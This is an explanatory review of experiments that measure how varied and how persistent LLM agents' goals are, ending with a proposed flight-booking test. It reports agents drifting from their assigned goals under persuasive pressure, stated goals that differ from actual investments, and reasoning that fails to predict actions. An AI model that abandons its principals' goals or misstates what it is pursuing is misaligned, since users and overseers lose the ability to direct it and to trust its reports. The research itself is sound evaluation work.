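Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In the first, agents set themselves a project, such as designing an ant-inspired routing algorithm. In the second, agents ran experiments on themselves, and one incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. In the third, agents philosophised about their own nature.

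| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1.54 |

Szeider reports the counts, from which the entropies can be calculated. The pooled entropy is 1.54 bits, of which 0.57 bits is the average entropy within a model and 0.97 bits comes from differences between models. The effective number of patterns is 2.9 for the whole collection and about 1.5 within a typical model.

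If every model had drawn its patterns at random in the overall proportions, the chance that at least three of the six would each repeat a single pattern in every run would be about 3%, so the differences between models are probably real. The entropies within models are much less certain. A model that chooses projects 80% of the time and each other pattern 10% of the time would still produce three identical runs about half the time. For a model that chose all three patterns equally often, the entropy measured from three runs would average 0.96 bits, well below the true 1.58 bits.

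The low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, may also have suppressed variety. They cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 both ran at zero and only Grok 4 varied. Repeated runs at temperature zero should in principle be the same, so Grok 4's variation may have come from small numerical differences on the servers or from the operator. In one Opus run, for example, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent spent its last cycle on how finitude creates meaning.

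The three patterns are also broad. GPT-5 designed artefacts in one run and built a system for managing personal knowledge in another, and both count as projects. If each subject had its own label, GPT-5's entropy would no longer be zero.

A second free-choice experiment shows that the software around a model can make its goals look alike. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let the small model Qwen3-4B choose its own programming tasks over many runs, using a file as long-term memory. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then chose the same task again. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

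Many of the tasks were standard exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator and a leap-year checker. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data. The agent also did not explore its files unless the prompt encouraged it to. Because it could read about its earlier tasks, its choices are more like a list of answers written in one sitting than a response set from independent runs. The experiment was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much of the repetition came from this memory and how much from the model's own tendencies.

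### Profit against emissions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal and then tried to draw them away from it. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. High-emission shares were forecast to grow by roughly 8% to 11% per quarter and low-emission shares by 1% to 2%, so the agent could not pursue both profit and climate goals. News articles and emails argued for the goal the agent had not been given, but did not instruct it to switch.

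For drift through action, the researchers compared the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its assigned goal under pressure, φₑ, with the share in an undisturbed baseline run, φ_b:

drift = max(0, φ_b − φₑ).

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2. Each score is an average over 20 runs with different random seeds. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the assigned goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

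In another version, the agent first had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions. This let the researchers measure drift through inaction, meaning a failure to sell the high-emission shares, which was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. All four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer ones.

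An agent that drifts may be repeating its earlier behaviour rather than pursuing a new goal. To test this, the researchers replaced all the agent's replies from the profit phase with a meaningless sentence. Agents did worse afterwards when their context contained more copies of that sentence. An agent that keeps buying oil shares may therefore be continuing a pattern in its context, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

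At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agent to state its goal, and a model judge classified the answer as the original goal, the competing goal, or a hybrid of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always stated the original goal. With both a switch and outside pressure, GPT-4o mini stated a hybrid or competing goal in a large majority of runs. Stated goals generally matched investments, but not perfectly. For example, after long profit phases without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted less than GPT-4o by both scores but stated a drifted goal more often.

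An average drift score doesn't show how many goals the runs pursued. Suppose the baseline is full investment in the assigned goal and average drift is 0.5. All 20 runs might put half their money into the assigned goal, or ten might keep that goal while ten abandon it completely. The entropy over goals is zero bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. Even in a full list of scores, some of the variation between runs would come from the prompts, because the seed also determined which articles and emails an agent read.

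### Shopping without stated preferences

Tests of web agents come closer to the trip to Rome. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built copies of six kinds of website and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or booking a flight. Some instructions said the user held a value, such as frugality or tradition, some gave a more concrete preference, such as vegan food, and the baseline instructions included neither. The researchers analysed 427 completed runs and recorded the final choice, the sequence of actions and the written reasoning separately.

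Keeping these records apart lets researchers distinguish goal from strategy. The researchers compared routes by the pairs of consecutive actions they contained, such as a search followed by a filter. Average similarity was 0.17 between runs with the same value or preference and 0.08 between runs with different ones. The stated value therefore affected the route, but even agents with the same value took quite different ones.

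When no value was stated, the agents tended to choose cheap, well-rated products. On average, the headphones they chose were at the 9th percentile of available prices, the milk at the 28th and the shoes at the 42nd. Gebreegziabher and colleagues interpret this as a default tendency towards frugality and conformity.

The page layout may explain part of this default. Agents often took the first option on the screen, and a language model had ranked the options. Agents also favored products with discount badges. When told to be frugal, they consistently bought the first discounted headphones, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less, so they were following the badge rather than the lower price.

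An agent's written reasoning did not reliably predict what it would choose. One agent, told that its user valued tradition, wrote that it would look for family-owned cafés, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. The coding of outcomes was also sometimes ambiguous. The researchers counted a shorter flight as a sign of concern for people and nature, but a traveller who cares only about convenience would book the same flight.

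The baseline condition had 55 valid runs across 14 tasks and four agents, or about one run per combination. These runs can show a shared tendency, but not whether the same agent would buy cheap headphones in some runs and highly rated ones in others.

### Weights on competing values

A language model can also pursue two goals at once and trade one off against the other. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated such trade-offs with an existing psychological model of polite speech. In a typical scenario, someone asks for an opinion on a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and the language model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing".

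The psychological model gives each reply u a total utility,

U(u) = ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u),

where the three terms are how well the reply conveys the truth, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it projects a chosen balance between honesty and kindness. The probability of a reply is proportional to exp(αU), where a larger α means more consistent choices. The researchers estimated the weights ω from how often each reply occurred. They also estimated φ, the balance that the speaker wants to project, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

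Commercial models reasoning at a low effort setting had a φ about 0.23 higher than versions without reasoning. Prompts asking for honesty or kindness moved the estimated weights in the expected directions, and the shifts were larger than those similar instructions produce in people. This is some evidence that the estimated weights capture something about what the model is trying to achieve, at least in this narrow setting.

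However, the method fits one set of weights to all of a model's answers, so it cannot show how many different goals the model pursues. If a model is blunt in half its runs and flattering in the other half, the fit still produces a single set of weights somewhere between the two. Murthy and colleagues could test for this by giving the model several scenarios in each run and checking whether two sets of weights predict the answers better than one.

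### New layouts and a useless key

Changing the environment tests whether behaviour follows the goal or an incidental feature of the setting. Arghal and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a marked goal. They reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped rows with columns and the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as always heading right.

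In a more revealing change, the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Overall, 97% of moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key. The paper does not report how many of these would be expected to go towards the key by chance.

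Another grid had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected this key in 67% of runs, so it seems to have favoured that path. A measure of task success can miss a secondary aim like this one, because pursuing it did not make the route longer.

The agent may have wanted the key for its own sake, or it may have believed that it would need one. To examine the agent's beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small networks that predict information from a model's activations. The best type of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. When the researchers planned a route on the decoded map, 58% of the agent's mistakes were sensible moves. In many cases where the agent seemed not to pursue the goal, it may therefore have been wrong about where the goal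 was.

The probes provide weaker evidence about the goal. They were trained to locate the goal square, not to detect whether the agent was trying to reach it. Replacing activations in a single layer at the positions the probes read also did not change the agent's moves, so the decoded information may not determine those moves.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test directly whether an action depends on the value of its result. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, researchers make the food worthless to it, for instance by letting it eat its fill, and then return the rat to the lever. No food appears during the test, so the rat cannot learn anything new about the lever. If the rat stops pressing, the action was goal-directed, and if it carries on, the action was a habit set off by the sight of the lever.

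Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of the devaluation experiment for language model agents but have not yet run it. Two identical copies of an agent would learn which response to each cue earns a reward, but one would get far more training than the other. The researchers would then make the reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer has value, and test both copies without feedback.

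These experiments compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour. An agent with a poor grasp of which response earns which outcome should ignore the devaluation after both brief and long training. An agent whose habits have overridden its goals should ignore it only after long training, and should respond to it normally if researchers can find and silence the internal pathway that links the cue directly to the response.

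Researchers could use the same method to clarify the result with the useless key, by stating outright that the key opens nothing. If the agent then stopped collecting it, the agent had probably expected to need it. If it continued, collecting the key would look more like a habit or an attraction to the key itself.

Devaluation could also sort runs by goal. Suppose flight A to Rome has sold out and the assistant is told that an employer will pay any fare. If the assistant had been trying to save the traveller money, it should switch from the cheaper flight C to the quicker flight B, and if it had been trying to keep the journey short, it should stay with B. But telling a model that price no longer matters is close to telling it what to do, so a model that switches may be following the hint. Changing the reward without telling the model avoids this problem but requires more training.

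Schulz and Scheuber add that a language model can reproduce human behavior in such experiments as its training text describes it. They therefore recommend asking other models to predict the result beforehand, since a result that all of those models predict cannot show what process produced it. The process matters less to a user who only wants to know which flights an assistant will book.

### How strongly a model pursues a goal

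Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve the goal it has been given. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

A model's score is 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average and full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17.5 cm. If the model averages 17 cm, its score is 0.8.

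The researchers estimated ability by testing the parts of each task separately. Models measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so. The ranking of the models was similar across four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

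Unlike a success rate, this score corrects for ability. But interpreting it still requires assuming that the model's only goal is the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught models to keep their answers short, so a low score could reflect a competing goal instead of a lack of effort.

How strongly a model pursues a goal and how many goals it pursues across runs are separate quantities, and averaging over runs can conflate them. Suppose only flight B (€120, 2.5 hours) and flight C (€100, 3 hours) remain, and the assistant books C in half its runs to save money and B in the other half to save time. Its average price is €110 and its average journey takes 2.75 hours, the same as with random booking, so it scores 0 for both low prices and short journeys. An assistant that picks flights at random gets the same scores, even though the first assistant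 pursued a goal as well as possible in every run. Giving each run several such choices and scoring each run separately would distinguish the two assistants, because each of the first assistant's runs would score 1 for one goal and −1 for the other.

### A design for counting goals across runs

The existing experiments contain most of the parts of a direct test. The version below combines them and is not a published protocol.

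1. Give the assistant an instruction that leaves the outcome open, such as "Book me a trip to Rome."
2. Let it begin each run in a fresh session and write a plan before it sees any flights.
3. Copy the run at that point, and show each copy a different list of flights on which the lowest price and the shortest journey never coincide.
4. Repeat the whole procedure many times, classify each run by its choices, and compute the entropy over the classes.

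An assistant asked for several choices in a row may imitate its earlier ones. Copying the run prevents this, because no copy sees another copy's choice. With six lists, an assistant that chooses at random would favour the same outcome every time in only 1 run out of 32. The lists should vary the price difference, the airline and the order of the flights, so that a preference for the first result isn't mistaken for a preference for low fares.

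Suppose a model always favours price in 20 of 40 runs, always favours time in 12 and makes mixed choices in the other 8. Leaving out the mixed runs gives an entropy of 0.95 bits, or an effective number of 1.9 goals. However, the mixed runs may reflect a third goal. If the model chooses the quicker flight in all of them whenever it costs less than €40 extra per hour saved, it is consistently pursuing good value. Counting these runs as a third class raises the entropy to 1.49 bits and the effective number to 2.8. If the choices follow no such rule, the runs should be reported separately as unclassified because random choices don't indicate a goal.

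In some runs, the assistant may settle on a goal only after it sees the flights. Copies made before then would make different choices even if each one pursued a clear goal. Copying the run again after the assistant has seen a first list would show whether its choices become more consistent.

### What could distort the count

Limited ability is a serious problem because even small error rates compound over six lists. The researchers should therefore also tell the assistant to find the cheapest flight and, separately, the quickest. Suppose it succeeds on 98% of lists for price but only 70% for time, because it often miscalculates stopovers. It would then pass all six lists in 89% of runs when seeking the lowest price, but in only 12% when seeking the shortest journey. Nearly all the runs in which it sought the shortest journey would be classed as mixed. Simpler timetables would help, as would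 a classification that allows for the measured error rates.

The wording of an instruction can affect how varied a model's goals appear. If a model prioritizes price over time in 90% of runs with one wording, and time over price in 90% with another, pooling equal numbers of runs gives an entropy of 1 bit, but the average entropy within each wording is only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits measure sensitivity to the prompt. Testing a single wording would miss that sensitivity, and mixing wordings without recording them would exaggerate how much the model varies when the wording is fixed.

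Asking the assistant to state its goal is a useful check but a poor substitute for observing its choices, as the agent that passed over family-owned cafés shows. Asking can also change its behaviour. In the fund experiment, GPT-4o stated its goal after a run, then pointed out that it still held high-emission shares and recommended selling them. Researchers should therefore ask the question in a separate copy of the run, after the last choice.

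An experiment that assigns the model a goal cannot show which outcomes the model would pursue if left to choose. If the instruction asks for the cheapest flight, a capable and obedient assistant always pursues that outcome, so the entropy of its outcomes is zero. Any variety is a mistake or a departure from the user's wishes. Drift scores and goal-directedness scores both come from experiments with assigned goals, so neither can substitute for a test with an open instruction.

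### Before and after reinforcement learning

There appears to be no published study that measures how varied a model's goals are before and after reinforcement learning, although relevant work may exist under another name. Researchers have found that models use fewer strategies after RLVR, but they tested this on problems with a fixed goal. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that diversity of meaning and style falls steadily during reinforcement learning, but it does not classify answers by the outcome the model pursues.

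The closest result comes from Murthy and colleagues, who fitted their model of polite speech at intervals during eight training runs. The runs combined two starting models, two sets of preference data and two algorithms, the reinforcement learning method PPO and direct preference optimisation, which does not use reinforcement learning. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model had more lasting effects than the data or the algorithm. Under PPO, φ, the balance of honesty and kindness that a model projects, ended near 0.7 in all four runs. Different models had therefore become similar on this measure, but this doesn't show whether any one model had become more consistent from answer to answer. The starting models had also already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment misses part of the change from a base model.

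The flight test could fill this gap if researchers ran it on the same model at several points in training. They would need to repeat the ability checks each time, because a model that learns to read timetables will produce fewer mixed runs even if its goals stay the same. They would also need several training runs, because a model trained only once could settle on price or time by chance.

The training reward should also affect goal-level diversity. A reward that depends only on the fare should reduce it. Even if every valid booking earns the same reward, random differences early in training could lead the model to favour one goal.
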